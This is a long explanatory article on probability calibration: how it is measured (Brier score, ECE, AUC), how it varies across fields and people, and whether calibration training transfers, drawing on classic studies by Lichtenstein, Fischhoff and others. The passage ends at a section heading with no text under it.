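# Does calibration training carry over to new subjects? Evidence from human judges and language models

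## What is calibration, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a judge states match how often the judge is right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them. Meteorologists, psychologists and decision analysts have studied calibration for decades because doctors, intelligence analysts and engineers act on estimates of how likely something is. Language models can also attach probabilities to their answers, and the same definition applies to them.

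Calibration training would be most useful if people could learn calibration once and apply it to every subject. Researchers use the word "transfer" for improvement on questions or tasks that the training did not include. It is not clear whether calibration transfers. It seems to differ by field. In his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Scott Plous cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, while people in most laboratory tasks show a lot. Yet Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report that one hour of general training made forecasters less overconfident and slightly more accurate on a wide range of questions about world politics.

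### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the formal definition. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the judge gave them, for all statements given the same probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance to one statement that turns out to be false has therefore not made a calibration error, but someone who gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements, of which 25 are true, clearly has.

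A person or model is overconfident when their average confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are correct, and underconfident when it is lower. For example, a person is overconfident at the 80% level if only 70% of the statements they call "80% likely" come true, and underconfident at that level if 95% do.

Well-calibrated forecasts can be useless. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. About half are boys, so the doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but parents learn nothing from the forecast. The doctor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (or, in a forecast, events that happen from those that don't). Forecasts can also show some discrimination despite poor calibration. A second doctor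 who always says 100% or 0% might be right more often than chance but still wrong often enough to be badly overconfident.

An old set of weather forecasts shows that discrimination can be measured even when calibration can't. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions that he had labeled by how confident he was. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 98.5% of the predictions marked "almost certain" came true, compared with 93.8% of those marked "normal probability" and 78.7% of those marked "doubtful". Cooke sorted his forecasts well, but we can't tell whether he was calibrated because he never said what percentage "doubtful" stood for.

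### Two ways of asking

Most experiments measure confidence in one of two formats. In the choice format, the person answers a question with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then states a probability between 50% and 100% that the answer is right. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thinks an answer is less likely than that should pick the other one.

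In the range format, each question has a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile. The person gives a low and a high figure that should enclose the truth with a stated probability, usually 80% or 90%. The experimenter then counts how many ranges contain the true value. If fewer do than the person claimed, the ranges are too narrow, an error called overprecision, which is large and persistent. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, while *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) puts the figure at as little as 50%.

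The two formats measure somewhat different things. Moore and Healy distinguish overprecision from overestimation, which is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right and got three. On a single two-choice question the errors cannot come apart. A person who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur has overrated both the answer and the precision of the knowledge behind it. (Psychologists also use "overconfidence" for ranking oneself too high against other people, which is a separate matter and has little to do with calibration.)

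### A worked example

Suppose a judge answers 100 two-choice questions, giving 90% confidence to half of the answers and 60% to the other half.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| Mean 75% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 10 points |

The judge is overconfident by 10 points overall, and all of the trouble comes from the answers given at 90%.

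The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A right answer given at 90% scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The judge's total is 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 24.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.245. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the judge did only slightly better by varying the probabilities.

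Why so little? The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to split the score into three parts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues give the version that fits this format:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² / N − Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)² / N

Here N is the number of answers and c is the share of them that are right. For each confidence level t, nₜ is the number of answers at that level, rₜ is the stated probability, and cₜ is the share of those answers that are right.

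The first term, outcome uncertainty, is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, the score the judge would have received by saying 65% on every question. With rain forecasts, the weather determines this term, but in the choice format it depends on how many questions the judge can answer, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that one might call it "knowledge".

The next term is calibration error, the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. Half of the answers are off by 0.2 and half are exact, so the term is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.

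The last term, resolution, measures discrimination and is subtracted because it counts in the judge's favour. The two groups of answers were right 70% and 60% of the time, each 5 points from the overall 65%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. If one group had contained all the right answers and the other all the wrong ones, resolution would have been 0.2275, enough to cancel the uncertainty term. The judge's resolution was about 1% of that. The total score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245, which is worse than the 0.2275 the judge would have scored by giving 65% for every answer.

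Researchers who work on language models more often quote two other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 20 points and half have no gap, so the ECE is 0.10. The psychologists Joe and Pauline Adams were using the same formula by 1961, under the name "mean absolute discrepancy score". ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a judge who is 10 points too sure gets the same score as one who is 10 points too cautious.

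AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which make 2,275 pairs. The right answer had the higher confidence in 700 pairs, the wrong one did in 450, and the other 1,125 are ties. The AUC is therefore (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.555. Confidence assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

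Suppose the judge now subtracts 10 points from every confidence rating, saying 80% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%. Mean confidence falls to 65%, the same as accuracy, so the judge no longer looks overconfident to a trainer who checks only the mean. The Brier score improves a little, to 0.235. But the ECE is still 0.10, because confidence is now 10 points too high in one group and 10 points too low in the other, and the AUC is unchanged. This is a confidence shift, a general lowering or raising of stated confidence with no better sense of which answers are right.

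The choice format can also hide discrimination, which Stone and Opel illustrate with another doctor. This doctor gives a 75% chance of a boy for some births and 25% for others, and is calibrated in both cases, so the forecasts separate boys from girls. If the doctor instead chooses "boy" or "girl" and states a confidence in that choice, every forecast becomes "75% sure that I am right", and measured discrimination drops to zero. Stone and Opel therefore prefer to ask for the probability of a fixed event on the full scale from 0 to 100%.

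### What training offers, and what it has to cross

A trainer can tell people the correct answers, which is outcome feedback, or show them how their stated confidence compared with their accuracy over many answers, which is performance feedback. (Stone and Opel treat lessons in the subject itself as a separate category, "environmental feedback".) People can work out their calibration from outcome feedback, but only if they keep a tally of their answers, sorted by the probability they gave. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's remark that nobody naturally groups events that way, so a person can be wrong on half of all "90%" predictions and never notice. Faulty memory makes miscalibration even harder to notice. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people later recalled having given higher probabilities than they had to events that then took place.

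Whatever people learn from either kind of feedback, four gaps may lie between the training and the place where they need it.

The obvious kind of carry-over is to a new subject, as when someone practises on geography and then judges medical questions in the same format. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, found in three experiments that over- and underconfidence vary systematically with the subject of the questions. A correction that suits one subject may therefore be too large for another, or in the wrong direction.

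Changing the task format can matter as much, even when the subject stays the same. Klayman and colleagues found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when people gave ranges. Even small changes in how one asks for a range have large effects. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe, in an online post, a study that asked for 80% ranges in two ways that ought to be equivalent. The ranges held the true value 39% of the time when people gave them directly and 57% when people gave the two end points as separate judgements. An earlier experiment, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, found a larger gap, though with only seven to nine people in each group. People asked to name extreme values for a quantity, with a 2% chance that the truth lay outside them, missed it 34% of the time. When the experimenter supplied the values and people only gave probabilities,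 the matching figure was 5%. Both groups judged the same sort of fact, so the gap is unlikely to mean that the second group knew more. Some of what looks like a trait of the judge comes from the question form, and practice with one form may not help with another.

Difficulty is a third gap. People lower their confidence when questions get harder, but not by enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that across 16 two-choice experiments the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the switch happens where they get somewhere between 70% and 80% right. Researchers disagree about how much of this is psychological. If confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, then a set of questions picked because few people got them right will show confidence above accuracy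 for purely statistical reasons. When Klayman and colleagues separated out such statistical effects, bias no longer varied with difficulty. Either way, people who learn to lower their confidence on hard questions may lower it too much on easy ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that training might need to cover hard and easy tasks separately to have any hope of generalizing.

The last gap is between checkable questions, whose answers the trainer has or will have in time to score them, and questions nobody can check. Every number in the worked example required an answer key. Lichtenstein and colleagues met a version of this problem when they considered using a formula to correct an expert's probabilities, based on the expert's errors on questions with known answers. They warned that this works only if the real questions are as difficult as the known ones. In this literature, difficulty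 means the share of people who get a question right, which can't be measured without the answers.

### What a fair test of transfer needs

A test of whether calibration carries over first needs an untrained control group, because people change between a first test and a second for reasons unrelated to training. In Stone and Opel's experiment, students judged which of two periods a work of art came from, and the group that received no feedback still got better at telling the easier works apart. Without that group, the experimenters could have credited such a gain to their training.

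The test also has to measure discrimination. Calibration scores alone cannot distinguish a judge who has learned something about their own knowledge from one who has made a confidence shift, or from one who has found that answering 65% to everything produces an excellent calibration graph. Discrimination scores tend to rise when a person merely uses more distinct levels of confidence, with no gain in real ability, so Stone and Opel kept the number of available levels the same for everyone.

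The new tasks should also include some on which people start out underconfident, a requirement experimenters forget more easily than the others. On a hard test, a habit of lowering confidence would look like transfer. Suppose a person gets 45 of 50 answers right at 80% confidence and 35 of 50 right at 60%, so mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 80%. If training on hard questions has taught this person to lower each confidence rating by 10 points, the gap doubles to 20 points, calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.19.

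Measuring calibration takes a lot of questions. A short test can contain a few deceptive items that nearly everybody gets wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and these will make even the most careful judge look overconfident. Chance can also hide poor calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe preliminary simulations of a judge who said 20% where 35% was right and 80% where 70% was right. On a test of 100 questions, that judge could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time.

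## Is a person equally well calibrated in every field?

Psychologists have not settled whether calibration is a trait that people carry from one subject to the next or a skill they have only in the fields where they acquired it. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) write that it is still unclear whether overconfidence is specific to particular domains or a general trait. Except where noted, the people in the studies below had no special training in calibration, so the results show how much a person's calibration varies between fields without such training.

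### Experts at their own work

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1967 and 1968 the US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from sites across the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points for the nearest of three forecast periods and 5 points for the most distant.

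Weather forecasters were not always this well calibrated. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities for 1,095 forecasts, and they overestimated the chance of rain across most of the scale. In 1974, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported the same bias in 7,188 forecasts from Seattle and Great Falls, Montana. They also asked two forecasters to name a middle value for the next day's high temperature, then state the probability that the actual high would fall within a band of 5°F or 9°F around it. Across 241 judgements, these probabilities were also too high.

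Predicting temperature is as much a part of a forecaster's job as predicting rain, so ignorance of the subject can't explain that result. Murphy thought the Weather Bureau's figures were better because they came from daily work by people who had used probabilities for years, while some of the other figures came from experiments or from events to which forecasters don't usually assign probabilities. If he was right, the "domain" in which forecasters are well calibrated is much narrower than the weather, and closer to one question asked in one way.

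Gideon Keren (1987) found similar evidence in bridge. He asked players to estimate the chance that a contract (a promise to win a certain number of tricks) would succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while less experienced players were overconfident. Both groups knew the game, but the experts had seen many more contracts succeed and fail.

Doctors were poorly calibrated in a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981). Nine physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. When the physicians gave their highest estimates, around 88%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

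Political experts have also been poorly calibrated. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they were sure would happen did not. Specialists did no better inside their own specialty than outside it, which gives little support to the idea that people are well calibrated about whatever they know best. The better forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and doubt their own, while the worse ones tended to explain most things by one big theory.

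### Does knowing a subject help?

Experts usually get more questions right than other people. They might also have a better sense of where their knowledge stops, because they have thought about the subject for longer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to separate these two advantages by giving psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. Their calibration was also the same on both.

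This is good evidence that studying a subject does not give people special insight. It is weaker evidence about professional experience, because graduate students have read a lot of psychology but have not had daily practice estimating the probability that a psychological claim is true and learning the answer the same day.

Different groups of people also seem to be similarly calibrated on the same kind of task. Forty members of the armed forces studying at the Defense Intelligence School answered 50 two-choice questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and were substantially overconfident. Nineteen employees of a research institute in Oregon produced much the same calibration curve on those questions, and so did British undergraduates on different ones. General ability seems to matter little. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared graduate students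 with their usual volunteers on sets of 73 questions matched for difficulty, the graduate students were only slightly better calibrated.

People can be overconfident about their motor skills as well as their knowledge. In *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, West and Stanovich (1997) had 123 college students take a knowledge test and play a game of motor skill, predicting their own performance before each block of trials. The students tended to be overconfident.

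People seem to be underconfident in some fields. In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) describe a general pattern of overconfidence on cognitive tasks and underconfidence in visual judgements. But other researchers have found overconfidence in visual judgements too. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each task was.

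### When a difference between fields is a difference in difficulty

Psychologists call the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It can make a person's calibration seem to differ between two fields when only the difficulty of the questions differs.

Gordon Pitz (1974) asked 38 students whether the populations of various countries exceeded certain figures. A week before the final exam, he also asked them about the grades they would get in his course. The two calibration curves were far apart. But Pitz had chosen hard population questions and easy grade questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap came from the subject, the difficulty or both.

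A person can also be overconfident on some questions in a field and underconfident on others. Stuart Oskamp (1962) asked psychology undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists to decide from 200 personality-test profiles whether each hospital patient had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates, for example, got 70% right with a mean confidence of 78%. But on the profiles that a statistical rule had marked as easy, all three groups were underconfident, with 87% right and a mean confidence of 83%.

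Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 16 two-choice experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. Mean confidence rose with accuracy across the experiments, with a correlation of 0.91. If the relationship is a straight line, from 65% confidence at 43% accuracy to 86% confidence at 92% accuracy, someone who gets 60% right in one field would have a mean confidence of about 72% and be overconfident by 12 points. In a field where the same person gets 80% right, mean confidence would be about 81%, which is only 1 point too high. The person would look poorly calibrated in the first field and almost perfectly calibrated in the second, without knowing their own limits any better in the second.

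Averages can hide differences in calibration between hard and easy items. In a 1960 experiment on hearing words through noise, five listeners who had trained themselves in calibration on twelve practice tests were overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones. The two errors cancelled, so the listeners looked well calibrated overall.

In the 1990s, two groups of psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin, argued that experimenters had produced much of this pattern through their choice of questions. Suppose someone has noticed that the colder of two cities is usually the one further north, and that this rule works for about 80% of pairs. Asked whether Rome or New York is further north, the person says New York with 80% confidence and is wrong. Quiz writers like that sort of question because it catches people out. On pairs of cities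 drawn at random, the same person would be right about 80% of the time and would be well calibrated. On a quiz full of such questions, the person would look overconfident, and the quiz would also count as hard because so many people got the answers wrong. These researchers reported that overconfidence shrank or vanished when they used representative samples of questions.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed to random error as a source of apparent miscalibration. Suppose a judge's confidence is right on average but varies randomly from one question to the next. Some answers given at 100% will have deserved 90%. None can have deserved more than 100%, so fewer than 100% of these answers will be right. At 50%, the bottom of a two-choice scale, the same error makes the judge look underconfident. Sorting questions by how many people answered them correctly creates a similar problem,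 because some questions are classed as hard partly by chance.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already answered part of the objection. They used questions from an earlier, larger test to make two tests of 50 questions each, and gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45. The calibration curves were essentially the same as those for hard and easy questions within the larger test. Bad luck in the first group's answers cannot explain the second group's errors. But a question that misled the first group would probably mislead the second as well, so the result doesn't answer Gigerenzer.

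Klayman and colleagues provide the best support for the claim that overconfidence depends on the field. After they removed the statistical effects, bias still differed between fields but no longer between hard and easy questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the remaining differences.

The complaint about quiz writers also barely applies to the studies of professionals. Nobody selects misleading days for a weather forecaster, and the patients in the pneumonia study came to the clinic because they had a cough. The gap in calibration between the forecasters and the doctors is too large to be explained by trick questions. It may still have causes other than the subject, because the two professions also differ in how often they state probabilities and in what happens when they are wrong.

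### The same people in several fields

Comparisons between professions involve different people, so they can't show whether someone who is well calibrated in one field is also well calibrated in another. To find that out, researchers have to test the same people in several fields, and the answer depends on what they measure.

Suppose Ann's confidence averages 80% in both geography and medicine, and Ben's averages 65% in both. Ann gets 85% of her answers right in geography and 60% in medicine, while Ben gets 60% and 75%. Ann is more confident than Ben in both fields, but which of them is more overconfident depends on the field. In geography, Ben is overconfident by 5 points and Ann is underconfident by 5. In medicine, Ann is overconfident by 20 points and Ben is underconfident by 10. We can't judge either person's discrimination from these averages, because they don't show whether that person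 was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

A person who sounds about equally sure in every field can therefore be more overconfident in some fields than in others, simply because their accuracy varies. Binnendyk and Pennycook similarly point out that measures of overestimation all depend on how well people do on the task, so a person should look most overconfident where they are least competent.

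The largest set of correlations comes from *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020), where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. In the study, 181 young adults in Grenoble did four two-choice tasks of 40 trials each. They remembered which words they had seen paired, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and added up the digits in a short string of letters and digits while remembering the letters. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 0% (a guess) to 100%.

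The researchers planned to measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, but dropped the plan because a guess on a two-choice question is right half the time, and it was unclear whether people who answered "0%" meant a 50% chance of being right. Their results therefore cover the general level of confidence and discrimination, but not overconfidence.

They measured discrimination by comparing how well a person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with how well it could have separated them, given the person's performance on the task. A value of 1 means that confidence made full use of the information behind the answers. AUC does not adjust for task performance, so two tasks can appear to depend on the same skill at judging one's own answers when they only depend on the same skill at answering.

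| Pair of tasks | General level of confidence | Discrimination, joint model | Discrimination, each person separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and letter-number sums | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and letter-number sums | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
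| General knowledge and letter-number sums | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

People who are more confident on one task tend to be more confident on others, but the relationship is weak. All six correlations in general confidence are positive, and five met the researchers' threshold for significance. The highest is 0.39, which means that confidence on one task accounts for about 15% of the variation between people in confidence on the other.

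The two columns for discrimination give different results. The joint model estimates everyone's discrimination together, allowing for the uncertainty in each person's score, and shows a clear correlation for five of the six pairs. When Mazancieux and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person and correlated the scores, only two pairs passed the threshold. With 40 trials per task, individual scores are noisy, which makes a real correlation look smaller. The researchers' simulations showed that the joint model recovers the true correlations better when there are few trials. However, the researchers had not planned the joint analysis before collecting the data, and its estimates are imprecise. The correlation of 0.69, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94. The study suggests that some discrimination is shared across fields, but how much remains uncertain.

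The strongest link in the joint model is between general knowledge and counting dots, even though general knowledge and word pairs both test memory. This is odd if calibration is specific to each subject. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people may be using signs of difficulty. Anyone can see that two circles hold nearly the same number of dots, and most people can tell a famous actor from an obscure one, but it is harder to see which pair of unrelated words will be difficult to remember. If so, someone good at noticing hard questions would show better discrimination wherever the difficulty is visible. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

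Earlier studies mostly found no correlation between a person's discrimination in one field and in another. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, describe an experiment by Gilbert in which people's confidence on two visual tasks was correlated with their confidence on a memory task. Their discrimination on the two visual tasks was also correlated, but it was not correlated with any measure from the memory task. Mazancieux and colleagues reply that many of the earlier studies had between 23 and 52 participants, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

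Gilbert's experiment controlled for difficulty by adjusting the visual tasks to each person. The program made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after any wrong one, which kept everyone at about 70% correct. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (Seow, Fleming and Hauser, 2025) used the same method on a memory task and a visual task, with 327 people and 150 trials of each task. When everyone is right equally often, anyone with higher mean confidence is also more overconfident, so this method largely avoids the ambiguity in the Grenoble study. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident on both tasks, and people who scored higher on compulsivity were more confident on both, so some of the bias evidently comes from the person.

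But people with equal accuracy can still differ in ability. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested 138 people on two visual tasks and on a memory task in which they could set themselves reminders. People who were less confident about what they saw set more reminders, but not more than would have earned them the most points. The researchers conclude that confidence on the visual tasks still reflected real differences in ability. A person who sounds unsure in several fields may therefore be describing their abilities accurately.

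The psychologists Bornstein and Zickafoose tested whether a witness's performance on questions with known answers could help others judge how far to trust the witness's memory of an event. They measured overconfidence, calibration and discrimination for both general knowledge and eyewitness memory. People were overconfident in both, and each measure in one was positively correlated with the same measure in the other. The results held in a second experiment, in which the researchers also tried giving people feedback about their overconfidence. These correlations justify some caution about a witness who has just been badly overconfident on a quiz, but they don't justify correcting the witness's stated confidence by a fixed amount, since the event may have been harder to remember than the quiz was to answer.

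### Which jobs go with good calibration

A person's general confidence carries over between fields to some extent, and discrimination probably does too, so the evidence is against the strong claim that people have a separate calibration for every field. But how overconfident a person is will often change from field to field, partly because accuracy changes more than confidence does and partly, if Klayman and colleagues are right, because of the subject matter itself. A good record in one field is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in the next, especially if the next is harder.

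People in the professions with the best calibration records judge the same kind of question repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player knows within minutes whether the contract succeeded. A doctor, by contrast, may never hear what happened to a patient who went home with a cough. A political forecast can take years to resolve, and people may still disagree about whether it was right.

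Clearly defined outcomes matter for calibration because forecasters who are unsure what counts as the event they are predicting can't learn consistently from their results. Winkler and Murphy studied a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, without knowing whether the forecasters counted a trace (less than a hundredth of an inch) as precipitation, so they scored the forecasts both ways. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they did not. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces were excluded, but too low if they were included.

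The consequences of each kind of mistake also matter. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters may overstate the chance of rain because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. The laboratory studies show no such bias, perhaps because mistaking a liqueur for a precious stone is no worse than the reverse. Doctors may have a similar reason to overstate the chance of pneumonia. If so, some of their error reflects caution rather than a mistaken belief about their own accuracy.

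Feedback also helps little when there is nothing to learn. In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, people studied charts of share prices and predicted whether each share would be higher or lower three weeks later. They were right 47% of the time, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

Only a handful of professions have been compared, and they differ in many ways besides feedback, so the comparison does not establish that quick, clear and repeated feedback produces good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether weather forecasters owed their skill in judging temperature ranges to training, experience, special instructions or the quantities they were forecasting. People can also be well calibrated without a job that gives them quick, clear feedback. Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli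 students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no experience of stating probabilities and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet their 1,921 judgements were very close to perfect calibration except at 0%, 70% and 100%.

Regular feedback does not always eliminate overconfidence, even in bridge. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned the actual results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still made overconfident predictions about the next session.

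## Does practice on one kind of question improve calibration on another?

To settle whether the benefits of practice carry over, researchers have to train people on one kind of question and test them on another, rather than compare professions. They have published few such tests, most of them small. When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the field in 1976, they found little research on whether training could correct poor calibration at all.

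### Eleven sessions of general knowledge

Adams and Adams, the two psychologists who scored calibration with the formula now called ECE, ran an early test of transfer between tasks. Their paper *Realism of confidence judgments* (1961) covered a wide range of tasks, including perception, motor performance and recall. People who trained on a series of tasks also became better calibrated on a task they had not practised, but they improved less on it than on the trained ones. They may have learned something general as well as something specific to the trained tasks. But some of the gain on the new task may have come just from getting used to stating probabilities.

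In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people on a single kind of question. Participants in the first experiment came to 11 sessions. At each one they answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave a probability for every answer. After each session the researchers showed them how their probabilities compared with their accuracy, but didn't tell them which answers were right. They could therefore improve only by changing how they used probabilities, not by learning facts.

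People learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cut the training to three sessions and saw the same pattern.

The training carried over modestly to tests with a different level of difficulty, different content, or four options per question instead of two. It did not improve calibration when people had to give ranges for unknown quantities or tell European handwriting from American. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips described these tasks in a 1982 update of their review.

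The training might not help with ranges, because they need a different correction. Someone who learns that their 90% answers to choice questions are right only 75% of the time can start saying 75%. On a range question, the researcher fixes the probability, so the person has to widen the range instead. They can't work out from the 75% figure how many miles to add to each end of a range for the length of the Nile.

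The handwriting result is more puzzling, because people chose between two options and stated a probability, just as they had in training. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) divide a confidence judgement into two steps, in which a person first arrives at a feeling of doubt or certainty and then translates it into a number. Because nearly all the learning followed the first feedback, they thought people had probably learned a simple adjustment to the numbers. But that adjustment should work on any task with the same kind of answer, and it did not work on the handwriting task. Koriat and colleagues therefore left open the possibility that some miscalibration arises earlier, in how people weigh the evidence for an answer. Judging a handwriting sample involves very different evidence from remembering which city is larger.

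A simpler possibility is that people's feelings of certainty are wrong by a different amount on handwriting than on quiz questions, so the correction they learned on quiz questions was too large or too small.

### Did the training last?

For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invited the 24 people they had trained to take another test, and 16 agreed. Six had finished the 11-session programme a year before, and ten had finished the short programme three to six months before. The researchers compared these 16 with eight probability experts and 13 untrained people recruited through a state employment office. The experts were Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, two of their research assistants and four other psychologists who had studied probability judgements. The results exclude one trained and one untrained person who seem to have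 misread some of the instructions.

Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. The questions were much like those in training, so the results bear more on how long the effects of training lasted than on how far they carried over to other kinds of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also measured the effect of difficulty, and they avoided the usual problem of sorting questions by how many people got them right. Each question involved two numbers, such as two populations, and they assumed that it would be harder the closer the numbers were. They counted the half of the questions with the largest ratios as easy. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

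In the table, calibration error is the second term of the Brier score formula. Sensitivity is the rise in a group's mean confidence from hard to easy questions, divided by the rise in its accuracy, so a perfectly sensitive group would score 1. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the accuracy at which each group would be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

| Group | People | Share right | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty | Accuracy at which bias disappears |
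|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68% | 0.0118 | 0.37 | 78% |
| Trained | 15 | 67% | 0.0055 | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | 8 | 75% | 0.0100 | 0.60 | 58% |

The training appeared to have lasted. The trained group's calibration error was about half that of either other group. Trained people had also become more careful about claiming certainty. They stated 100% confidence in about 10% of their answers and got 96% of those right, while untrained people stated 100% confidence in 22% of their answers and got 85% of those right.

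Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were not convinced that the trained group was really better calibrated. The group may have been lucky in the test it was given. Its members were best calibrated on a test where they would get about 63% right, and they got 67% right on the one they took, the same score as in their last round of training. If confidence rises in a straight line with accuracy, the figures in the table imply that on an easier test, with 80% right, the trained group would be underconfident by about 12 points and the untrained group by only about 1. Trained people were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, so their training would not have helped them raise their confidence on the easier test.

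The comparison has other weaknesses. A third of the trained people did not come back, and those who did may have been the ones who enjoyed the training or did well at it. The researchers asked the trained people and the experts to be as well calibrated as possible, but did not ask the untrained group to do so.

All eight experts were underconfident, by an average of 7 points. The 19 employees of the Oregon research institute, who did similar work but knew nothing about calibration at the time of their test, had been badly overconfident. The experts had read the research and seem to have overcorrected. They applied what they had learned from other people's mistakes to their own answers, which is also a kind of transfer, but they did not know how large a correction to make. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff hoped that readers who knew about both errors would do better, and offered to score the first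 40 who wrote in to try.

The experts did respond more to difficulty than the other two groups, something no training programme had achieved. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on the research contract, nevertheless describes the experts as no more sensitive than untrained people to differences in their own knowledge. The sensitivity scores of 0.60 and 0.37 seem to contradict this. The later statement may refer to something narrower, because it is based on the shape of the calibration curves, which show how steeply accuracy rises with stated confidence, not how confidence responds to difficulty.

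### From a quiz to a witnessed event

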